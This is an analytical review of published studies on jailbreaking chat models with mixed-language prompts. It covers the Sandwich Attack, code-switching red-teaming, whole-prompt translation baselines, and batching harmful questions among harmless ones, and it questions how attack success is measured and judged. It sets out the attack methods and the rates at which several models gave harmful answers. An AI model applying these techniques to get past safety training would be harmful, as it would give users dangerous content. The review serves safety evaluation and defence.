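# Mixed-language prompts as jailbreaks of safety-trained language models

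## What mixed-language prompts are and how their success is measured

A mixed-language prompt is a request to a language model that uses two or more languages in a single turn. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and research on that training has concentrated on English. A prompt that gets past the training is called a jailbreak. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether harmful requests succeed as jailbreaks more often in mixed languages than in a single language. Sending a model risky requests to find its failures is called red-teaming.

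### Switching, translating and respelling

People who speak several languages often mix them within one sentence or message, which linguists call code-switching. The switch can fall between sentences, as in "The bus leaves at nine. No llegues tarde" (the Spanish means "don't be late"). It can also fall inside a sentence, as in the title of Poplack's 1980 linguistics paper, *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish y termino en español* (the last words mean "and I finish in Spanish"). Poplack argued that balanced bilinguals tend to switch at points where the word order fits both languages, so that the sentence follows the grammar of both. A sentence that changes language at almost every word will usually violate that constraint, and few people would write one unprompted.

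Some linguists use "code-switching" for switches between sentences and "code-mixing" for switches within them. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) records this distinction but notes that many writers ignore it. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), one of the main jailbreak studies, treats the two terms as synonyms, which is simpler.

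Mixed sentences usually have a dominant grammar. *Duelling languages* (Myers-Scotton, 1993) describes this with the Matrix Language Frame model, in which one language, the matrix language, supplies the grammar of the clause, and words from the other, the embedded language, fit into it. "She left her paraguas on the train" has English as its matrix language and one Spanish noun, meaning "umbrella". "Dejó su umbrella en el tren" means the same thing, with the languages' roles reversed. The model makes testable predictions about word order. *Switchmate! An Electrophysiological Attempt to Adjudicate Between Competing Accounts of Adjective-Noun Code-Switching* explains that in a clause with a Welsh verb, the adjective should follow its noun even when the adjective is English.

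The idea lets experimenters hold the grammar constant and change only the inserted words. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, kept an English frame around every test prompt and inserted Chinese or Spanish phrases into it.

Mixing languages within a prompt is different from translating the whole prompt. "¿Dónde está la estación?" is a translation of "Where is the station?", and it is still in a single language. Mixing languages is also different from transliteration, which changes only the script. "कल मिलते हैं" and "kal milte hain" are the same Hindi sentence ("see you tomorrow") in two scripts. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats the mix of languages, the mix of scripts and the use of translation as separate ways an attack can vary.

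Code-switching and transliteration often occur together. "Kal ki meeting cancel hai" ("tomorrow's meeting is cancelled") mixes Hindi with English and writes the Hindi in Latin letters, as a great deal of Hindi–English chat does. Hindi in Latin letters has no settled spelling, and Gupta and colleagues point out that this variation complicates tokenization, the step that cuts text into the units a model processes. If such a prompt jailbreaks a model, the cause may be the spelling rather than the language mixing.

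### Why safety training might miss a mixed sentence

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up many languages. Developers then give it safety training, fine-tuning it on human preferences and feedback from other AI systems so that it refuses certain categories of request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) observed that the initial training data is much larger and more varied than the safety training data, so a model ends up with abilities that its safety training never covered. They named the resulting failure mismatched generalization, in which a model still follows instructions when the input is of an unusual kind but no longer refuses the requests it was trained to refuse.

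Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to read it during pretraining, and followed encoded instructions that they refused in plain English. The paper listed translation into other languages as another way to exploit the same failure. It distinguished this failure from competing objectives, in which a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse, as role-play jailbreaks mostly do.

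Mismatched generalization is a hypothesis about training data that the companies have not published, and Wei and colleagues worked only from the models' answers. Still, it gives a fairly definite prediction that mixed-language prompts will work as jailbreaks only when the model understands them well enough to answer and its safety training covers such prompts badly. Light mixing may leave enough plain English for the model to recognise a request it should refuse. Very heavy mixing may make the request unintelligible to the model, which then neither refuses nor gives any useful help. A good experiment has to distinguish that outcome from a real jailbreak, which is difficult.

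### The translation results that mixing has to beat

The first large results came from translating whole requests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English and had people label each as a bypass, a rejection or unclear. The model engaged with under 1% of the requests in English, 53.08% in Zulu and 43.08% in Scots Gaelic.

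The abstract gives a higher figure, 79%, which counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of four low-resource languages. This is a fair measure of exposure, since an attacker with a translation tool can easily try all four, but it is a poor standard for judging a mixed-language prompt that gets one attempt.

The unclear answers matter as much as the bypasses. Refusals fell to 4.62% for Hmong prompts, but unclear answers made up 66.53% of the responses and bypasses only 28.85%. Guarani prompts produced 65.77% unclear answers and 15.96% bypasses. In the unclear answers, GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English.

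In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a test set for jailbreaks in languages other than English.

Deng and colleagues' MultiJail set holds 315 harmful requests, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Native speakers translated every request from English into nine languages. Deng and colleagues graded the languages by resource level, meaning how much text exists for training. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of CommonCrawl, a large scrape of the web, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%.

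They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, using GPT-4 itself to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. The share of unsafe answers rose as resources fell:

| Language of the request | ChatGPT, unsafe | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
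| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Deng and colleagues added a ready-made English role-play jailbreak to the translated requests and got much higher rates, 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4. With the requests in English, the same jailbreak reached 72.06% and 28.25%, so translating them added about 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4.

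Resource level is less precise than the thresholds suggest. Yong and colleagues classify Hindi and Arabic as high-resource and Bengali as medium, while Deng and colleagues classify Hindi and Arabic as medium and Bengali as low. Comparing individual languages is therefore safer than comparing groups. The two teams report similar figures for Bengali on the same model, 13.27% and 12.7%, although they used different requests and judges.

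Those single-language rates are the baseline for judging mixed prompts, because a comparison with English alone cannot show whether the mixing had any effect. Suppose a Bengali–English mixture had drawn harmful answers from that version of GPT-4 12% of the time. That would be twelve times the English rate, but no higher than the rate for plain Bengali.

### Four measures, and how they come apart

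The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, but studies define a harmful answer differently. Yong and colleagues counted any on-topic engagement, following Wei and colleagues, who deliberately ignored the quality and accuracy of the answer. Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 1 for breaking ethical, legal or safety guidelines, taking clarity and detail into account, and set the threshold for a successful attack at 0.5.

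The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Yoo and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a refusal phrase anywhere. Zhou and colleagues also count answers that deflect or that give a safety warning instead of what the user asked for.

Unsafe compliance is a narrower measure than most versions of attack success. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as unsafe compliance only if it contains operationally useful content that advances the harmful aim, so failing to refuse is not enough.

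Comprehension is whether the model understood the request. Yoo and colleagues give credit for any relevant answer and any refusal, but not for an answer that only repeats the prompt or remarks on its languages. Crediting every refusal probably overstates comprehension, since one recognisable word might be enough to trigger a refusal. Zhou and colleagues tested comprehension separately by asking the model to identify what each prompt was requesting.

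An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in mixed language and gives these answers, with attack success meaning on-topic engagement:

| Kind of answer | Number | Attack success | Refusal | Unsafe compliance | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 50 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Apology, then usable harmful detail | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
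| Usable harmful detail, no apology | 12 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| On topic, but too vague or wrong to use | 10 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Misreads the request, or just translates it | 20 | no | no | no | no |
| **Total counted** | **100** | **30** | **58** | **20** | **80** |

The refusal rate is 58%, so 42 of the 100 answers do not refuse, but only 12 of those 42 are useful to an attacker. Another 8 useful answers are among the refusals. In practice, Yoo and colleagues found that 19.7% of the answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, contained refusal phrases but still delivered harmful content.

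Suppose the same 100 requests in English had drawn 84 plain refusals and 16 usable answers. Mixing languages would then have cut refusals by 26 percentage points and raised unsafe compliance by 4, and a headline could accurately report either change.

Mixing languages in a prompt can lower a model's refusal rate and its unsafe compliance at the same time. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues sent 370 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in English and in a Chinese–English mixture. The mixture lowered the refusal rate from 71.4% to 63.2% and unsafe compliance from 14.9% to 6.5%. By subtraction, at least 13.7% of the answers to the English prompts and at least 30.3% of the answers to the mixed ones neither refused nor helped. Some of these may be fragments, because the experiment cut answers off at 256 tokens,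 a couple of paragraphs at most. Mixing therefore made the model safer as measured by usable harm, although its refusal rate alone would suggest the opposite. The study also found that translating whole prompts into Chinese significantly raised unsafe compliance on only one of five models.

The judge that applies the labels is usually another language model. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the main judge matched a human reference on refusal for 182 of 185 answers and on unsafe compliance for 178. That is good agreement, but in the study's pilot, replacing one judge with another on identical answers from a Gemini model raised the unsafe-compliance rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. The gap between two ways of writing the prompt changed little, from 11.5 points under the first judge to 9.9 under the second.

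People also find it hard to tell deflections from jailbreaks. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of code-switched speech, two annotators sorted 180 answers into refusals, deflections and jailbreaks. They disagreed on 24, of which 21 were between deflection and jailbreak and none were between refusal and jailbreak. Comparing prompts within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing raw success rates across studies with different judges.

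With that caution, the studies since 2024 can help answer three questions. The first is how much mixing languages increases attack success compared with English and with the same request written wholly in the other language. The second is which languages matter and in what proportions, including whether a few foreign words in an English sentence are as effective as a mixture of ten languages. The third is whether newer models resist mixed-language prompts better than the models of 2023 and 2024 did. A fall in attack success counts as progress only if the models still understand the requests.

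## A harmful question among harmless ones in other languages: the Sandwich Attack, 2024

In *Sandwich Attack*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024) tested six chatbots with messages that switch languages only between sentences. Each message contained several questions in different languages, one harmful and the rest harmless, and the model had to answer all of them. The authors describe the languages as low-resource, though they included Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues grade as high-resource.

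Upadhayay and Behzadan took 50 harmful questions from the Forbidden Question Set, a published collection, and translated them with Google's translation service. Ten of the questions were about illegal activity, and five came from each of eight other categories, such as malware, fraud and hate speech.

They did not send every model the same prompt. When a version failed on one model, they changed it until something worked:

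| Model | Questions per message | Other changes | How harmful the answers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 5 | For some questions, a false claim that the request was permitted | Highest harm scores, many unsafe answers |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 5 | Standing instructions in German | Below Bard, close to Llama 2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (Meta) | 5 | Standing instructions in German | Below Bard, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo |
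| Gemini Pro (Google) | 9 | Safety settings at their minimum | Lower scores, partly because it refused some questions |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 5 | Standing instructions in German | Safer than the four above |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 5 | Standing instructions in German | Most safe answers, fewest unsafe ones |

GPT-4, the main judge, translated each answer into English, labelled it safe, unsafe or neutral, and scored it from 0 to 100 on six factors, including degree of harm and accuracy. Upadhayay and Behzadan report that, across the five models other than Claude, the attack succeeded more than half the time and 38% of answers were safe, so at most 12% were neutral.

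That success rate is what a persistent attacker can achieve by tuning the prompt to each model. Upadhayay and Behzadan also reworded harmful questions that models tended to refuse, and found that changing the sampling settings could get a harmful answer from Gemini Pro or Llama 2 after a failed attempt. The ranking of the models is even less reliable, because they tested Gemini Pro on nine questions with its filters turned down and Claude on five.

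Some attacks seem to have failed because the model did not understand the prompt. Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes answered a different question instead of the harmful one, for example explaining how to generate electricity when the question was about a nuclear weapon. Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute this substitution to safety training. But Gemini Pro also sometimes copied the questions without answering them, even when none was harmful, so the problem was at least partly that it could not handle the format.

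### Models as judges of their own mixed-language answers

Upadhayay and Behzadan had Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo score their own answers for harm, and had GPT-4 score the same answers. Each model scored the answers once in the original mixture of languages and once after translating them into English. All three gave higher harm scores after translating, and GPT-4's scores rose the most. Gemini Pro gave its own untranslated answers higher harm scores than GPT-4 did, so leniency towards its own answers doesn't explain the result.

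This matters for defences in which a model checks its own answer before showing it to the user, because a check on the raw mixture would miss harm that the same model can recognise in English. A judge that overlooks harm will also undercount the attack's successes. The number of answers counted as unsafe rose for GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 when Upadhayay and Behzadan used Google to translate the answers into English, had GPT-4 label the translations and then reviewed the labels by hand.

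Claude 3 Opus did somewhat better as a judge, though all the numbers here are very small. Claude and GPT-4 disagreed on six of Claude's answers, and a human annotator agreed with Claude on four of them. However, Claude labeled more of its answers safe when it translated them itself than when it read Google's translations, which suggests that a model's own translation can lose some of the harmful content.

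The experiment has no comparison with answers written wholly in one low-resource language. GPT-4 might have judged the harm in an all-Basque answer just as poorly as in a mixture of Basque, Polish and Korean. The experiment therefore shows that these models judged harm better in English, but not whether mixing languages made their judgement worse.

### How much of the effect came from the languages

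Upadhayay and Behzadan explain the attack by analogy with the attentional blink from psychology, in which people who have just noticed one target often miss a second that follows closely. They suggest that handling several languages distracts the model from the harmful question. As evidence, they report that when they asked a model what its main task had been, it usually said it was to answer each question in its own language. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own processing is not a measurement of that processing, and the prompt had told the model to answer the questions that way.

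They also suggest that English text in a prompt triggers refusals. In one example, GPT-4 gave more specific harmful detail when the prompt contained no English, and Claude 3 Opus refused under English instructions but answered under German ones. But Bard answered harmful questions under an English instruction. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that mixing languages matters, because a prompt written entirely in Basque also contains no English.

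The evidence that fits the language-mixing explanation least well comes from Upadhayay and Behzadan's own pilot. Before building the attack, they asked Bard harmful questions in one language at a time. It refused a question about explosives in all five languages. But given five privacy questions, it answered four in Vietnamese, three in Kannada, three in Gujarati, two in Arabic and one in Thai. Without any mixing, Bard therefore answered 13 of 25, or 52%, which is about the success rate of the full attack. The comparison is loose, since the privacy questions were fairly mild and an answer is not always harmful. Still, Upadhayay and Behzadan then chose Vietnamese, the language in which Bard had refused least, for the harmful question in the full attack, so Bard's poor results there may be due in good part to Vietnamese.

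The attack changes the language of the harmful question, the number of tasks and the question's position all at once. A fairly simple experiment could separate their effects. It would keep the harmful question in Vietnamese and send it alone, then in the middle of four harmless Vietnamese questions, then in the middle of four harmless questions in four other languages. The difference in results between the first two messages would show the effect of the extra tasks, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of mixing languages. Moving the harmful question within the five-question messages would show the effect of position.

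Nobody appears to have published that comparison. Yoo and colleagues later reran the attack alongside word-level mixing, which is a different comparison. Two other teams have run parts of the control, asking several questions at once without mixing languages.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, put a harmful question between two harmless ones, with the whole message in either English or Chinese. This sandwich was one of four components in a longer jailbreak prompt, alongside devices such as role-play. They ran 32 harmful questions 25 times each per language, with and without the sandwich, and human reviewers labelled the answers. These are the attack success rates:

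| Model | Chinese, with sandwich | Chinese, without | English, with sandwich | English, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 31.5% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 82.0% | 69.1% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.6% | 86.4% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 89.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 75.3% |

On average the sandwich added about 3 points to the success rate, though it seems to have lowered the rate for Gemini in Chinese. Removing the most effective of the other components cut success by 17 to 60 points. This is limited evidence that the format does little without the mixture of languages, because the other components may already have accounted for most of the success, and a three-question message is a weak version of the attack. Upadhayay and Behzadan got no harmful answers when they tried three questions.

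Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner test in *Safety in Batches?*, which studies the effect of sending many questions in one prompt to save computing costs. Their prompts were entirely in English. They placed one harmful question among eleven school maths problems, with instructions that discouraged refusing, and also sent the harmful question alone under the same instructions. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers did.

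The harmful questions succeeded 1% to 3% of the time when asked alone. When asked among the maths problems, they succeeded 55% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 65% on Microsoft's Phi-4, 52% on GPT-5.3-Chat and 66% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extra questions therefore raised the success rate by 51 to 65 percentage points, even though each prompt used only one language. Most of the increase came with the first few extra questions.

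This makes it quite plausible that the Sandwich Attack worked mainly because of the number of questions. It isn't proof, because these models are two years newer and Upadhayay and Behzadan used different instructions.

Position mattered too. In batches of seven, Kim and colleagues got these success rates:

| Model | Harmful question first | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 51% | 44% | 33% |
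| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 42% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 37% | 14% | 3% |

These figures suggest that the three-question version of the Sandwich Attack may have failed because the harmful question came last. Upadhayay and Behzadan thought the prompt was too short to overwhelm the safety mechanism. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of length by padding a twelve-question prompt with irrelevant text, from 936 tokens to 4,000. The success rate on Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model, fell only from 82% to 79%, so length seems a poor explanation, at least for English prompts.

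Their measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B are also evidence against the attentional blink. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether a prompt was harmful. At the harmful question itself, the predicted probability of harm was 0.91, regardless of how many questions surrounded it. At the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, the probability fell from 0.85 with two questions to 0.17 with ten. In a separate analysis, the model attended more to the harmful question in successful attacks than in failed ones. The model's activations encoded the harm, but the signal faded before it could produce a refusal. The mechanism might be different for mixed-language prompts, but nobody has shown that it is.

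Kim and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on 500 batches of five questions, using pairs of better and worse answers, and the attack's success rate fell below 1%. Testing the Sandwich Attack on those retrained models would take little effort. If it still worked, the languages would be contributing something that the extra questions do not.

### A filter built to catch it

A year after publishing the attack, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) presented a defence in *X-Guard*. X-Guard is a guard, a separate system that labels text as safe or unsafe before it reaches the chatbot or the user. It detects the language of a message, translates the message into English and passes the translation to a small safety model. It also checks for the Sandwich Attack's format and, if it finds it, translates the questions one at a time.

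The guard model X-Guard correctly labelled 83% of 100 test messages as safe or harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B, a widely used guard from Meta, correctly labelled 62%. Each message contained three questions, and the test used Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. Half the messages were harmful, so a guard that labelled everything safe would score 50%.

Each guard probably made mostly one kind of error. Upadhayay and Behzadan also report F1 scores, which drop when a classifier does much better on one class than on the other: 82.49 for X-Guard and 55.59 for Llama Guard. If those are averages over the safe and unsafe classes, only two results are possible for each guard. X-Guard either caught every harmful message and wrongly flagged 17 of the 50 safe ones, or missed 17 harmful messages and flagged no safe ones. For Llama Guard, the number is 38. X-Guard's 83% accuracy fits both possibilities,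 although a filter that misses 17 of 50 harmful messages is very different in practice from one that blocks 17 of 50 harmless ones.

The conditions favoured X-Guard, since it was checking for this exact format and its translation component had supported four of the five languages even before the authors extended it. On ordinary single-language text in 132 languages, X-Guard's accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 97.2% in English. Its authors call it a proof of concept.

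It is also unclear whether the languages caused Llama Guard's difficulty. When Kim and colleagues gave its successor, Llama Guard 4, harmful questions in English, it flagged 92% of them when each was sent alone, 63% when each was sent with two harmless questions and 27% with eight. X-Guard avoids that problem by splitting up the message, which would help just as much if all three questions were in English. The test did not include the same messages in English or give Llama Guard the questions one at a time.

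## Ten languages in one sentence: Code-Switching Red-Teaming, 2024–25

Yoo and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST and the internet company NAVER switched languages within a single sentence, a method they call code-switching red-teaming (CSRT). For each of the 315 harmful requests in MultiJail, they gave GPT-4o the English original and its nine human translations and asked it to merge them into one sentence that used all ten languages. A harmless sentence of this kind would be "Where 可以 trovare una buona 식당 gần the station?", which asks in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean and Vietnamese where to find a good restaurant near the station.

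GPT-4o often left out some of the ten languages, so the finished prompts contain 7.83 on average. English accounts for 20.9% of the tokens, and each of the other nine languages for between 7.5% and 10.4%. Yoo and colleagues used every sentence as GPT-4o wrote it. They argue that code-switched text is incomplete by nature, so its quality is less of a concern. But bilingual people's code-switching is mostly grammatical, and a sentence that has lost words may no longer express the same request.

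The paper's opening example starts as an English question built on a stereotype about gay people in San Francisco. The mixed-language version drops the words that carried the stereotype, leaving little more than a question about the city and gay people. GPT-4o described San Francisco's history as a centre of gay culture and rights, and the judge gave the reply the maximum score for harm, although the printed part is harmless. In this case, the mixing seems to have produced a milder question, which the model answered reasonably. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

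### Results against English, Javanese and the Sandwich Attack

They tested ten models, the commercial ones in May and June 2024, and used GPT-4o as the judge. For six of the models, they also sent the requests in English, Chinese, Korean and Javanese, and in the format of the Sandwich Attack. These are the attack success rates, with averages added:

| Model | English | Mixed | Sandwich Attack | Javanese | Korean | Chinese |
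|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 29.52% | 21.46% | 19.01% | 16.57% | 13.49% |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 26.03% | 22.08% | 21.02% | 19.37% | 18.10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 3.18% | 7.25% | 8.89% | 13.40% | 6.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28% | 33.63% | 31.90% | 28.59% | 22.47% | 19.02% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45% | 46.74% | 45.88% | 41.11% | 30.15% | 21.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13% | 43.17% | 39.16% | 37.17% | 27.35% | 23.25% |
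| Average | 14.2% | 30.4% | 28.0% | 26.0% | 21.6% | 17.0% |

The mixed prompts did best on every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's rate went from 13.65% in English to 26.03%.

In the abstract of their paper, published at the ACL conference in July 2025, Yoo and colleagues report "46.7% more attacks" than in English, but the table doesn't support that figure. On average, the rate rose by 16.2 percentage points, or about 114%. Even the smallest relative increase, GPT-4o's, was 91%.

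The other four models are unlikely to explain the difference. They are larger versions of the open models, and their results appear only in a chart without printed values, on an axis that starts at about 20%. If all four had scored 20% on the mixed prompts, they would have had to average about 23% in English for the ten-model increase to be 46.7%. That is higher than their own mixed rate and any English rate in the table. The appendix adds results for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, but those were not among the ten.

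The headline figure more likely comes from dividing the wrong way round, because the English average is 46.7% of the mixed average. Qwen's mixed rate also happens to be 46.74%. Yoo and colleagues do not show the calculation, but by their own numbers, the headline figure understates the increase over English.

The increase over a single low-resource language is much smaller. Javanese alone averaged 11.8 points above English and the mixed prompts added another 4.4, so Javanese alone achieved nearly three quarters of the gain. The mixed prompts beat Javanese by 5 to 6 points on four models and by 10.5 on GPT-3.5, but did 5.7 points worse on Claude. With 315 requests, chance alone could shift the difference between two such rates by roughly seven points either way. Only GPT-3.5's gain is therefore convincing by itself, although gains on five of the six models are some evidence of a real effect.

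Javanese may not be the hardest single-language baseline. The table covers three of MultiJail's nine translations and omits Bengali, in which Deng and colleagues got more unsafe answers from GPT-4 than they did on average across low-resource languages.

For the Sandwich Attack, Yoo and colleagues surrounded each harmful question with harmless ones in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, drawn from published question sets. They don't describe tuning the prompt to each model, which may be why the average success rate of 28.0% is so far below the rate of over 50% that Upadhayay and Behzadan reported. They conclude that switching languages within a sentence works better than switching between sentences. I would not put much weight on that ranking, because the average difference is 2.4 points, the difference on Qwen is only 0.9, and the Sandwich Attack did better on Claude.

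### The judge and the English baseline

The English rates look too high. With the same English requests, Deng and colleagues got unsafe answers from earlier OpenAI models less than 1% of the time, but Yoo and colleagues report 15.43% for GPT-3.5 and 13.65% for GPT-4o. The models may have changed somewhat, but the difference is probably mainly due to the judge's criterion.

In English, 99.18% of GPT-4o's answers contained a refusal phrase, so nearly all the answers that counted as harmful must have contained one too. Some answers of this type give real help after an apology, but others don't. In one published example, Llama 3 70B responded to a request about a severe injury with a sentence of obvious advice, then warned that the act was harmful and declined to say more. Yoo and colleagues count that as both a refusal and a successful attack, although an attacker would have learned nothing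 from it.

The published rates may also be average scores rather than shares of answers, despite the judge's cut-off of 0.5. GPT-3.5's rate for hate-speech requests in Chinese is 0.26%, which is a tenth of one request out of 38. A single answer with a score of 0.1 would produce that figure, and averaging over ten runs could too. If the rates are average scores, they can rise because harmful answers became more detailed, even if there were no more of them.

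One author checked the judge, GPT-4o, by rating 120 answers by hand. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ones at about 0.90 for attack success, while Llama Guard's reached only 0.61. But all 120 answers were to mixed-language prompts, so the check did not cover the English baseline. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts and was one of the models tested.

If the judge overcounts by about the same amount in every language, the differences in percentage points are still meaningful but the relative increases are not, because a 12-point rise nearly doubles a rate of 14% but multiplies a rate of 1% by thirteen.

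Overcounting may vary with the kind of request, however. Yoo and colleagues broke down GPT-3.5's results by category:

| Category | English | Javanese | Sandwich Attack | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00% | 2.63% | 2.37% | 7.63% |
| Bias | 1.96% | 3.92% | 5.85% | 17.06% |
| Violent crime | 18.52% | 25.14% | 24.19% | 32.13% |
| Non-violent crime | 24.32% | 26.84% | 24.86% | 30.45% |
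| Unethical behaviour | 20.00% | 17.00% | 35.41% | 29.33% |
| Undesired information | 7.69% | 10.26% | 13.49% | 15.13% |

The rise over English is largest for bias, at 15.1 points, and smallest for non-violent crime, at 6.1. Yoo and colleagues take this to mean that mixing is especially effective for the harms that language researchers have traditionally studied. The San Francisco example suggests another explanation. The offence in a biased question often lies in a few words, which can easily be lost when languages are mixed. The judge also received an English translation of the request, and if that translation restored the offensive wording, the judge could have marked down an innocent answer.

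### Why refusals fell further than harmful answers rose

All six models refused the mixed prompts less often than the English ones, and understood them less well:

| Model | Refusal, English | Refusal, Javanese | Refusal, mixed | Comprehension, English | Comprehension, Javanese | Comprehension, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.84% | 59.87% | 52.73% | 94.16% | 67.87% | 65.40% |
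| GPT-4o | 99.18% | 67.00% | 54.18% | 89.05% | 59.33% | 67.22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98.96% | 77.49% | 67.03% | 95.43% | 61.75% | 80.25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.51% | 48.24% | 45.08% | 97.18% | 54.89% | 78.11% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 94.37% | 61.02% | 52.11% | 90.16% | 68.33% | 85.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.88% | 56.38% | 53.85% | 91.08% | 66.76% | 70.18% |

Compared with English prompts, mixed-language prompts lowered refusals by an average of 43 percentage points but raised attack success by only 16, so many of the answers that were no longer refusals were not harmful. About 41% of Llama 3 8B's answers to mixed prompts neither refused nor contained harmful content. This estimate assumes that the 19.7% of its answers that combined a refusal phrase with harmful content were responses to mixed prompts, as the context suggests.

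Some of those answers came from models that had not understood the prompt. For example, GPT-3.5 responded to the request about a severe injury by translating its opening words into several languages. But Llama 3 8B failed the comprehension test on only about 22% of the mixed prompts, so much of the 41% must have been relevant, harmless answers.

Anyone who reuses the dataset can therefore get very different results depending on the scoring rule. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to carry safety training over to other languages, includes CSRT among its tests and treats only safe refusals as failed attacks. Taken literally, that rule counts an answer that only translates the prompt as a successful attack. It would raise GPT-4o's attack success rate on the mixed prompts from 26% to at least 46% without any change in its answers.

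Comprehension also helps to explain the small gain over Javanese. Average comprehension was 74% for mixed prompts and 63% for Javanese ones, and five of the six models understood the mixed prompts better. Dividing average attack success by average comprehension gives 41% in both cases. On average, then, a model that understood the request was roughly as likely to answer harmfully whether the prompt was mixed or Javanese, and mixed prompts succeeded more often mainly because models understood more of them. This pattern does not hold for every model, since the ratio is much higher for mixed prompts on GPT-3.5 and higher for Javanese on Llama 3 8B.

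I would treat that calculation with caution, because the comprehension scores are noisy. GPT-4o scored 89.05% in English, below its 93.71% in Chinese. Under the rubric, a refusal counts as understanding the prompt, and 99% of GPT-4o's English answers contained a refusal, so its English score should have been close to 100%.

A separate test with harmless questions avoids most of this difficulty. Yoo and colleagues took 300 general-knowledge questions from MMMLU, a multilingual exam benchmark, and mixed their languages in the same way. Average comprehension across the six models fell from 97% in English to 81% on the mixed questions, still above the 71% for Bengali. Accuracy fell from 75% to 56%, and GPT-4o's fell from 89.43% to 70.90%. The models' harmful answers to mixed prompts probably contained more mistakes too. The judge's instructions mention accuracy, but the judge is a language model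 and may fail to detect errors in a dangerous procedure.

Qwen 1.5 7B understood the harmless mixed-language questions best, at 87.62%, but earned only 47.53% of the credit for accuracy, so relevant answers were evidently easier to give than accurate ones.

Yoo and colleagues also infer that harmful content makes a prompt harder to understand, because comprehension was lower for the harmful mixed prompts than for the harmless ones. But the harmless set used German, Japanese, Portuguese and Hindi where the harmful set used Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai and Javanese, so the difference may come from the languages or the questions.

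### Why Claude resisted the mixture

Claude 3 Sonnet's rate of 3.18% on mixed prompts was lower than its rate in any of the three single languages apart from English. The appendix shows a similar pattern for the other two Claude 3 models. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.21% on mixed prompts and 7.81% in Korean, and Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three, scored 9.04% on mixed prompts and 11.32% in Javanese.

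Yoo and colleagues suggest that Claude had already seen the test requests in training, a problem known as data contamination. Nearly all of MultiJail's requests come from Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues, and the company very likely trained Claude on them. The dialogues are public, though, so other developers could have trained on them too.

Contamination would account for Claude's English rate of 1.27%, but it explains the mixed-language result less well. If Claude 3 Sonnet had recognised the requests, it should have refused more of them, but it refused 67.03% of the mixed prompts and 84.31% of the Korean ones. Its answers to the mixed prompts were still less harmful, and about 30% of them were neither refusals nor harmful.

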